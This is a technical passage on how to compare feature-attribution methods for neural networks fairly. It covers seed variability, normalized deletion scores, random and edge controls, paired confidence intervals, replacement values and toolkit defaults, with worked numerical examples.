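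*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many networks that do about equally well on test data of the same kind as the training data. Arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the initial weights, determine which of these networks a developer gets. The researchers trained 50 ResNet-50 classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy on ImageNet averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Even on ordinary photographs, two of these networks gave different labels 16% of the time on average.

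Pixelation shows that the networks differ, but an experiment with the language model BERT comes closer to showing what each one relies on. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT to work out which of two people a pronoun refers to, and all had an accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%. The test sentences mentioned a profession and could be resolved without stereotypes. For each network, the researchers measured how much the pronoun's gender changed the probability of the profession, and correlated this with the share of women in that profession. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so similarly accurate networks relied on the stereotype to different degrees.

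Other shortcuts come from the training data, which a new random seed does not change. Doctors sometimes draw ink around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous. If the training photographs include these marks, any network that learns to use them will be more accurate on similar photographs. The attribution maps of several networks may then all highlight the ink, so agreement between networks does not show that their evidence is medically relevant.

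### How much maps change when a network is retrained

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, retrained networks of the same design with a different random seed, order of training examples or dropout rate (the share of units that training switches off at random). For each pair of networks, they trained a simple classifier to guess which network a map came from. If M is its accuracy,

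Consistency = 1 − average of 2·|M − 0.5|

Consistency is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right. For a DenseNet-121 that detected fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays, consistency was 0.17 for integrated gradients and 0.33 for SHAP maps, the latter corresponding to a classifier accuracy of about 83%. On MNIST, it was 0.07 for SHAP maps of a small convolutional network but 0.94 for those of a support vector machine, an older kind of model whose training problem has a single best solution.

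This measure is very strict. Suppose two networks always get identical maps, except that one corner pixel is 0 for one network and 0.01 for the other. The classifier can always tell them apart, so consistency is 0, though no user would care about the difference. The comparison also included wrong predictions, because it covered the whole test set and the chest X-ray networks were wrong about a quarter of the time.

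Explanations look more alike under a more lenient measure, pixel-level correlation. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) compares ten trained versions of each of several networks that model judgements of whether images are authentic. LIME maps from versions of the same network had an average correlation of about 0.85, and Grad-CAM maps were also similar. Maps can correlate this strongly and still differ in ways that a classifier can detect.

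The experiments closest to the case of several correct networks use text. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) trained a news article classifier 200 times. Accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%, so the study compared maps only among 100 networks with statistically equivalent accuracies. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, also used only texts that every selected network labelled the same way. They explained each prediction with LRP and correlated each network's map with the average map of the others.

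In one task, the networks had to tell sentences containing "John" from sentences containing "James". Their maps agreed almost perfectly, with nearly all the importance on the name. When a random word replaced "James", the evidence for the second class became the *absence* of "John", and the correlation between the networks' maps for that class fell to around 0.7. LRP can assign importance only to words that are present, so it could not mark this absence. The maps may therefore have varied even though the networks were all using the same evidence.

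### Accurate estimates from background noise

In October 2026, researchers at Case Western Reserve University described a network that gave accurate answers based on irrelevant evidence. Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* summarises the study, which Redad Mehdi and collaborators published in *Communications Materials*. Two networks estimated the proportions of two crystal structures in a titanium alloy from X-ray diffraction patterns. Both had first trained on ordinary photographs, and one had also trained on simulated diffraction patterns. The researchers then trained both on the same 250 real patterns.

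The two networks had similar accuracy on conventional tests. Attention maps and robustness tests showed that the network without simulated training relied on background texture and pixel noise. The other relied mainly on the Bragg reflections, the parts of the pattern that the crystal structure produces. The robustness tests matter because the attention maps could be wrong.

An accurate map for the network that used noise would mark the background. A map that marked the reflections would look more plausible, but it would hide the network's reliance on noise.

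### Each network has its own range of deletion scores

A tester might hope to settle the matter by comparing deletion scores, but these depend on the network as well as the map. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this for the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average fall in the score as features are removed one by one:

AOPC = (1 / N) · Σ_{i=1}^{N} [f(x) − f(x without the first i features)]

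If we remove the most important features first, a high AOPC is good. It gives much the same information as the area under the deletion curve, where a low value is good.

Two of their examples are linear networks with four features:

f₁ = 0.2·x1 + 0.3·x2 + 0.1·x3 + 0.4·x4

f₂ = 0.1·x2 + 0.7·x3 + 0.2·x4

f₁ and f₂ both output 1 at (1, 1, 1, 1), and zero is the replacement value for features. The correct order of importance is known for each, but it scores 0.75 for f₁ and 0.90 for f₂. The score is higher for f₂ only because most of its output depends on a single feature.

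Interactions between features can have an even larger effect. Edin and colleagues also compare a network that needs only one feature from each of two pairs with a network that needs both. Maps for the first network can score between 0.325 and 0.6, and maps for the second between 0.65 and 0.925, so even the worst possible map for the second network scores higher than the best possible map for the first.

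Their solution is to find the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of removal could achieve for the same network and input, and rescale:

Normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

(The paper's equation subtracts the highest value in the numerator, but its algorithm correctly subtracts the lowest.) The next table adds a faulty map for f₂ that swaps its two most important features.

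| Network and order of removal | Falls in the score | AOPC | Possible range | Normalized AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁, correct order (x4, x2, x1, x3) | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.50 to 0.75 | 1.00 |
| f₂, correct order (x3, x4, x2, x1) | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.35 to 0.90 | 1.00 |
| f₂, faulty order (x4, x3, x2, x1) | 0.2, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.775 | 0.35 to 0.90 | 0.77 |

By the raw score, the faulty map for f₂ beats the perfect map for f₁. Normalisation reverses this.

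Trained networks also have very different ranges of possible AOPC scores. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp reviews. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first model but poor for the second.

Edin and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on twelve language models and compared the rankings before and after normalisation. For AOPC with the most important words removed first, the rank correlation ranged across datasets from 0.25 to 0.93 for models and from 0.81 to 0.99 for methods. Normalisation therefore mostly changed which *model* seemed to have the most faithful explanations. They describe this pattern as consistent across all datasets, but their results contain one exception. With the least important words removed first, the ranking of models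 on one dataset did not change, while the correlation for methods was 0.86.

For a single input and network, normalisation cannot change how the methods rank, because the same limits apply to all of them. It can change how they rank on average over many inputs, because dividing by the range gives more weight to inputs whose range is narrow.

### What normalisation leaves unsolved

Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of removal, which is impractical for more than about a dozen features. Edin and colleagues therefore use beam search, which builds up orders one feature at a time and keeps only the best B at each step. For N features, this takes about B·N² runs of the network. With B = 5, a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes, but models trained on one news dataset needed B = 1,000. A photograph divided into 196 patches would take about 190,000 runs at B = 5, and removing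 single pixels would take too many runs to be practical.

Normalisation also doesn't make masked inputs more natural, and Blücher and colleagues found that networks differ in how they respond to them. If a network's score drops sharply as soon as anything is masked, every masking order gets nearly the same AOPC. The range is then close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies small accidental differences. The search for the highest score may also find an order that scores well because the network handles unnatural inputs badly, which makes faithful maps of that network look worse.

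Even a reliable normalised score measures only how well a map's ranking fits the network. The map for the network that relied on noise in diffraction patterns could have a normalised score of 1 if it ranked the noise correctly.

### Testing every method on every network

A tester can separate the effects of networks and methods by applying every method to every network. For example, x1 and x2 could represent two stretches of road in the earlier photograph of a car, and x3 the car. The *road network* is the three-feature model from earlier, min(1, x1 + x2) + 0.1·x3. The *car network* is 0.1·x1 + x3. Both have a score of 1.1 at (1, 1, 1). The table shows the share of attribution that falls on the car, with a baseline of zero for integrated gradients.

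| Network | Input gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Road network | 100% | 9% |
| Car network | 91% | 91% |

Suppose one company sells the road network with gradient maps and another sells the car network with integrated gradients. A buyer who saw only those two combinations would find 100% and 91% of the attribution on the car and conclude that both networks recognise it. Applying each method to the other network shows that something is wrong.

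Comparing methods within each network keeps the evidence the same, so any difference comes from the methods. The two methods disagree about the road network because its response to the road has saturated. Raw deletion scores suit this comparison because the range on each input is the same for all methods.

When the same method is used to compare different networks, the results are harder to interpret. A difference may mean that the networks use different evidence, or that the method works better on one of them. For example, Grad-CAM averages gradients, which loses nothing on an ordinary ResNet but can mislead on VGG-16. Deletion scores need to be normalised before they are compared across networks. A difference in evidence is more credible if several unrelated methods find it, and testing it directly is better still. Removing both stretches of road lowers the road network's score from 1.1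 to 0.1, but the car network's only to 1.0.

The comparison should also include several training runs of each design, or a difference between two random seeds could be mistaken for a difference between two designs. *CASE* (2025) trained DenseNet-201 with five seeds and tested whether maps for different classes differed. All methods passed with every seed, and their ranking stayed consistent. On other designs, most methods failed. Results about methods may therefore hold when a network is retrained but not when its design changes.

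An explanation method built into one network can't be tested on other networks. The tester can still apply the same post hoc methods to all the networks, including that one, and check whether its built-in maps agree with the post hoc maps.

### Why the more confident network may use worse evidence

Rescaling a network's logits changes its confidence without changing the evidence it uses, so the more confident of two networks may still rely on the road. Calibrating both networks does not show which one uses relevant evidence, because irrelevant evidence can be highly predictive. Watson and colleagues describe a pneumonia network that relied on signs of which hospital an X-ray came from, such as a metal token that radiologists place in the picture. Some hospitals had higher rates of pneumonia, so the token helped to predict the disease. As long as the X-rays come from the same hospitals, a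 well-calibrated network should be more confident when such a token is present. The pneumonia network did not generalise to other hospitals.

Good calibration on familiar data can also hide differences between networks. D'Amour and colleagues compared two networks for detecting eye disease that differed only in their random seed. The networks' calibration was nearly identical on images from the four types of camera in the training data but clearly different on images from a fifth type.

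A better test changes the suspect evidence and keeps the relevant evidence the same. For the pneumonia network, a tester could cover the token, or move it to an X-ray from a different hospital, and check whether the prediction changes. Deciding that the lungs are relevant and the token is not still requires medical knowledge.

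## How should a comparison be carried out?

A comparison should start from the claim that the explanation has to support, and the tester should settle the network, the score and the measures before seeing any results. Otherwise the tester can easily end up with a test that favours a preferred method. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) scored three methods on small chest X-rays under 18 combinations of common settings, and each method came first under at least one combination.

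The steps, in order, are:

1. Write down the claim that the explanation must support.
2. Fix the network, the class and the score to be explained.
3. Set each method's options on data that the comparison will not use.
4. Drop methods that fail basic checks.
5. Choose measures that test the claim, and include controls that ignore the network.
6. Repeat the tests with different replacement values.
7. Report every result, including the ones that conflict.

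### Matching the measure to the claim

The claim "If our network relies on the hospital's stamp, this method's maps will mark the stamp" is specific enough to test, whereas "This map is faithful" is too vague. The table lists suggested measures for four common uses.

| Use | Claim to test | Suitable measure | Poor substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a shortcut | The map marks the shortcut if the network relies on it | Share of planted shortcuts found in networks trained to use them, then the effect of removing the suspected feature | Overlap with the region an expert would mark |
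| Predicting the effect of a change | The attributions predict how the score responds | Infidelity, computed with the changes the user has in mind | Deletion area, which ignores the sizes of the attributions |
| Naming evidence sufficient for the decision | The marked features alone preserve the prediction | Sufficiency or insertion, keeping the same share of the input for every method | Average Drop, which rewards keeping more of the input |
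| Helping a person judge a prediction | People judge better with the map than without it | A trial with right and wrong predictions and a group that sees no map | Ratings of trust or satisfaction |

The first three rows roughly match the claims of dependence, correspondence and retained support that Shanklin and colleagues distinguish. A user who has a single change in mind can make it and run the network without a map. A map is more useful when there are too many possible changes to try them all.

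The tester should also name one main measure in advance, because the more measures there are, the more likely some method is to lead on one of them by luck.

### Giving every method the same task

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (*Explaining AI-Image Detection*, 2026) compared attribution maps for a detector of AI-generated and AI-edited photographs in shopping reviews. They required every method to explain the detector's logit and recorded any method that could not as invalid, instead of letting it explain something else.

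A comparison should use the same unit of attribution, a similar number of network runs and, where possible, the same layer for every method, as Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) recommend in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*. Each method's options should be tuned on data that isn't used in the comparison, because tuning can change a method's score a lot. For example, the choice of baseline greatly changed the score of integrated gradients on CLEVR-XAI.

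Changing one option at a time shows where an improvement comes from. Several recent versions of integrated gradients use a generative model to turn noise into the input image and add up gradients along the way. This changes both the baseline (noise instead of black) and the path (curved instead of straight). *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) tested the two changes separately. Straightening the path between the same endpoints left the maps as good or better. Swapping the noise baselines between images improved the deletion scores in every setting, so the baselines did not need to match their images. Plain random noise, without a generative model, did at least as well as the full procedure.

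Kavak and Wachinger also criticise DiffIG, which steers its path with a reward trained on the same measure used to test it. With the steering switched off, DiffIG still kept 96–99% of its best score. However, they are promoting their own method, which averages over several noise baselines and ranked first of 15 on seven of their nine measures. Changing the baseline also changes which difference in the logit the map divides up, so the old and new maps explain slightly different things.

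Some basic checks are quick to run. If the attributions from integrated gradients clearly violate completeness, the calculation used too few steps. Methods that sample masks should give nearly the same map with a new random seed. Running all the code on a small function with known attributions, such as the three-feature model, can catch a reversed sign or the wrong score. If the claim is about what the network learned, the tester should add a randomisation test.

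### Controls that ignore the network

A method's score means little until the tester knows what a map made without the network would score. Kuturin and colleagues use three such controls:

- A *random order* shows how much the score changes when the tester removes anything at all.
- An *edge detector* shows how well a map can do by tracing the structure of the image.
- A *centre-weighted map* shows how much a method could gain from photographers' habit of putting the subject in the middle.

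Kuturin and colleagues accept a map only if the confidence interval for its advantage over the best control is entirely above zero. In their deletion tests, 12 of 17 maps beat the random map on edited photographs and eight beat it on fully generated ones. The edge and centre maps did not beat it on either set, and the centre map was worse than random on generated photographs. But when the task was to locate the edited region, the centre map did as well as the best method. The hardest control to beat therefore depends on the measure, which is a reason to include all three controls.

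Established methods do not always beat a random control. In *EvalAttAI* (2023), only the input gradient and SmoothGrad did so with statistical significance on every network, while integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM did not.

The random control should resemble the maps it is compared with. Song and colleagues found that removing a random rectangle can do far more damage than removing random pixels, so a smooth method such as Grad-CAM should have to beat random blobs of about the same smoothness.

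A correct map can also look like a control. If a network relies on outlines, an accurate map will resemble an edge map. The tester then needs inputs on which the two would differ, such as photographs with strong edges in the background. A method may also fail to beat a control because the test used too few images. If it does beat the control, its maps contain some information about the network, but they may still be inaccurate.

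### Which inputs to include

A test that uses only correctly classified inputs supports conclusions only about those inputs. That is enough for studying why the network got certain cases right, but not for a clinic that wants attribution maps to help doctors catch errors, because nobody knows in advance which predictions are wrong. Correct predictions also tend to be more confident, so saturation may affect them differently.

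Including wrong predictions also causes a problem, because if a detector barely responds to an edit, there may be little for a map to show. Kuturin and colleagues built an earlier detector that classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and on those photographs they measured no advantage for any map over a random one. The best solution is to explain the predicted class in every case and report results for correct and wrong predictions separately.

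### A paired comparison on ten photographs

Suppose methods A and B explain the same ten photographs. For each photograph, the tester subtracts A's deletion area from B's. A low area is good, so a positive difference favours A. The (invented) differences are

0.06, 0.02, −0.01, 0.05, 0.03, 0.00, 0.04, −0.02, 0.07, 0.01

Their mean is 0.025 and their standard deviation is 0.030, so the standard error is 0.030 / √10, or 0.0096. With ten differences, the t-distribution gives a multiplier of 2.26 for a 95% interval:

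0.025 ± 2.26 · 0.0096 = 0.003 to 0.047

Pairing removes the variation between easy and hard photographs. If each method's areas had a standard deviation of 0.15 across photographs, treating the two sets of areas as unrelated would widen the interval to about −0.12 to 0.17.

If the photographs are a random sample and the differences are roughly normally distributed, this is some evidence that A has the lower average deletion area. The conclusion applies only to this network, this score, this replacement value and photographs of this kind. It also depends on the photograph that gave 0.07, because without it the interval would be −0.001 to 0.041, which includes zero.

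The result doesn't show that A is better for every photograph, since B did better on two. It also doesn't show that A is more faithful, because A's maps may just be smoother, or A may mark pixels whose removal produces especially strange images. Even if the average difference is above zero, 0.025 may be too small to matter.

Near-duplicate photographs make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the ten photographs show only five scenes, with two similar results for each: 0.07 and 0.06, 0.05 and 0.04, and so on down to −0.01 and −0.02. Averaging within scenes leaves five independent differences, and the interval becomes −0.014 to 0.064. Kuturin and colleagues had 368 edited photographs of only 217 distinct scenes, so they resampled whole scenes to calculate their intervals.

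Comparing many methods has a similar effect. Ten methods form 45 pairs, and even if no methods differed, about two of the 45 intervals would exclude zero on average. A simple correction is to divide the 5% error rate by 45 and use intervals of about 99.9%. For the ten photographs, this interval runs from −0.02 to 0.07. If only two methods were compared, at the usual 95% level and with the same spread, reliably detecting an average difference of 0.01 would take about 75 photographs.

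### Varying the replacement value

In a deletion test on handwritten digits, Wickstrøm and colleagues show that the ranking of attribution methods can depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. Lower scores are better. With random noise, the input gradient scored 20.23, KernelSHAP 23.94 and LRP 25.19. With blur, LRP moved from last to first at 19.31, ahead of the input gradient at 22.96 and KernelSHAP at 24.87.

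This can happen even with a linear network. For the score 3·x1 + x2 at (1, 5), setting x1 to zero lowers the score by 3 and setting x2 to zero lowers it by 5, so x2 matters more. If the tester instead lowers x1 and x2 by 1 each, one at a time, the score falls by 3 and 1 respectively, so x1 matters more. Input × gradient ranks the features correctly for the first test, and the input gradient does so for the second. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this kind for linear models, comparing replacement by zero with added noise.

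Picard and colleagues also tested more than 15 methods on ImageNet networks. Deletion rankings changed a lot with the replacement value, while insertion rankings were much steadier. That steadiness is only partly reassuring, because 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the images were still very unlike ordinary photographs. The symmetric relevance gain did not fully stabilise the rankings when they included more methods and replacements than Blücher and colleagues had.

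The tester can first do a quick check by running the network on an image made entirely of the replacement. If the network confidently predicts a class, the replacement is adding evidence of its own. Picard and colleagues found this for most of the replacements they checked. The tester should then repeat the comparison with every replacement that suits the question and report each ranking. If method A beats method B with all of them, the choice of replacement doesn't explain A's advantage. If the order changes, the tester should report that it depends on the replacement.

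### Sales forecasts and a random control

*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) gives a good example of controls and repeated seeds. The network predicts 16 days of grocery sales from the previous 90. Kechyn drew 30 of 174,685 sales series at random, without filtering out the ones that were hard to explain, and removed or restored parts of each input in order of attributed importance. The result for each series is the gap between the curve for this order and the curve for a random order. A larger gap is better for both removal and restoration. The intervals below are calculated from the published t-values.

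| Test | Mean gap | Standard deviation across series | 95% interval | Mean gaps with five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.217 | 0.24 | 0.13 to 0.31 | 0.216 to 0.263 |
| Insertion | 0.271 | 0.44 | 0.10 to 0.44 | 0.269 to 0.284 |

The attributions clearly beat a random order on average. But the standard deviations are at least as large as the means, so the explanation of any one series may be much worse than average, as Kechyn points out. The five seeds changed only the background data that the SHAP method sampled. The network was the same each time, so the results don't show what would happen after retraining.

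The test also doesn't seem to match the claim. The paper proposes explaining a forecast by revealing groups of inputs, such as the recent trend or promotions, one after another and recording how the forecast changes. The test ranks single input positions and depends on SHAP's background data, so it appears to support the SHAP ranking instead. The proposed contributions do add up exactly to the forecast, but they would do so whatever order the groups were revealed in, even though the order changes each group's share.

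### Ten methods judged by eye

Atemkeng, Chuma and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark Analysis of Saliency-Based Explainable Deep Learning Methods*, compared ten methods on a network that sorts radio galaxies into two types, one brightest near the centre and the other at its outer lobes. They inspected maps for six galaxies and preferred Score-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM because these marked the bright regions that define the types. The other methods often marked noise or whole columns of pixels.

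The stated purpose was to check whether the network had learned meaningful features or artefacts. Choosing the method whose maps show the expected features assumes that the network learned those features. The noisy maps may be faulty, or the network may partly rely on noise, as one of the networks for X-ray diffraction patterns did.

The study has no controls. The most obvious one would be a map that copies the brightness of each pixel, which would mark the centre of one type and the lobes of the other without using the network. The preferred methods also usually explain the last convolutional layer, while most of the others trace the prediction back to the pixels, so the comparison is partly between layers.

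Atemkeng and colleagues report which maps looked most sensible to them on six images, and leave numerical measures to future work. A follow-up could dim the lobes, or replace the background with noise from another patch of sky, and check which change lowers the score. It could also plant an artefact in the training images and check which methods highlight it.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items, which they offer as a proposal and not as an agreed standard:

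- *The question*: the network and the score explained (1), what counts as a feature and how the map was processed for display (2), and the baseline (3).
- *The method*: what it means for a feature to be absent (4), the path or sampling scheme (5), which axioms hold (6), and the number of samples, the seeds and the approximation error (7).
- *The evidence*: the result of a randomisation test (8), at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability (9), and the known weaknesses that apply (10).

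The checklist is for papers that report or rely on attributions, so a comparison needs a few more items. In one example, integrated gradients has an insertion area of 0.74 on a ResNet-50. A reader can't tell whether 0.74 is good without a control's score, and the example doesn't give the replacement value used in the insertion test. A comparison should report both, along with how the tester chose the inputs, the paired intervals and any methods that failed to run. If it covers several networks, it should give the results for every method on every network.

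### Toolkits and their defaults

Toolkits save programming, but their default settings are still choices about how to run the comparison. *Quantus* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2022) presents a Python package with more than 30 measures of faithfulness, stability, localisation, complexity, randomisation and agreement with axioms. By default, its pixel-flipping test ranks features by their signed attributions, replaces one feature per step with black and records the softmax probability.

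Each of these defaults can affect a comparison. On handwritten digits with a black background, blacking out a background pixel changes nothing. Removing one pixel at a time is very slow for photographs. The map (0.5, −0.9, 0.1) ranks the second feature last if signs are kept, but first if absolute values are used. And if the maps explain the logit, the test measures a different score from the one they explain.

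Quantus' *User guidelines* recommend including a random explanation and warn that the original authors have not verified the implementations. An example notebook, *Tutorial Metric Parameterisation Analysis*, warns that faithfulness correlation is sensitive to the replacement value, the number of features removed at once and the number of runs. In the three-feature model, changing only the number of features removed reversed the ranking.

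Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, present a package for tabular data with six attribution methods, a random control and 11 measures. Six compare a map with a known answer, using the agreement measures by Krishna and colleagues. Two measure how much the prediction changes when the tester disturbs the important or the unimportant features, and three measure stability. The package also compares the scores between groups, such as men and women. These are some of its results for a logistic regression on credit data:

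| Method | Rank correlation with the known answer | Change in prediction when important features are disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.076 |
| Input × gradient | 0.291 | 0.046 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.045 |
| Random | 0.002 | 0.039 |

The perfect score for the input gradient suggests that the "known answer" is the model's weights, which would explain why SHAP looks poor. SHAP multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from a reference value. If an applicant's income equals the reference, SHAP correctly gives income an attribution of zero, whatever its weight. Integrated gradients normally includes a similar multiplication, so its perfect score implies that the package left it out. The ranking therefore mostly separates methods that report weights from methods that report contributions, which are what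 a lender needs to explain a particular refusal.

### Combining results into one number

Averaging is easiest to defend when all the numbers measure the same thing. Wickstrøm and colleagues rank the methods under every plausible setting of one measure and average the ranks, which leaves less room to choose a convenient setting. Over four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and the input gradient 0.41, where lower is better. The ranks varied far too much between settings for the gap between LRP and KernelSHAP to be meaningful.

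Average ranks also depend on which other methods take part:

| Setting | Order of A and B alone | Order after adding C and D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | B, A | B, C, D, A |

When only methods A and B are compared, A has the better average rank, 1.33 against 1.67. Adding methods C and D to the comparison changes A's average to 2.00 and leaves B's at 1.67, so B ranks better even though A's and B's attribution maps are unchanged. Reporting the paired differences in the original scores avoids this reversal.

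Averaging scores for different claims is harder to justify, because someone has to decide how much stability should count relative to faithfulness. Doubling one weight in ADCC moved Grad-CAM from last place to first. If one method is at least as good as the others on every relevant measure, the tester doesn't need weights. Otherwise, the tester can set minimum requirements for the secondary measures and rank the methods that meet them by the main measure. A weighted total is reasonable if the tester bases the weights on the intended use, fixes them in advance, and reports the separate scores.

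Averaging several runs of a method that samples masks reduces random error without changing what the map measures, but averaging maps from different methods usually does change it. In the three-feature model, the average of the gradient map (0, 0, 0.1) and the integrated gradients map (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) is (0.25, 0.25, 0.1), which gives neither the slopes nor the shares of the total. A combined map can still be useful as a ranking. One that Kuturin and colleagues built from image regions beat the random control on both edited and generated photographs, and took 12.4 seconds per map against 44.9 for occlusion. However, a combination of methods is a new method, so it has to go through the same comparison as the others.
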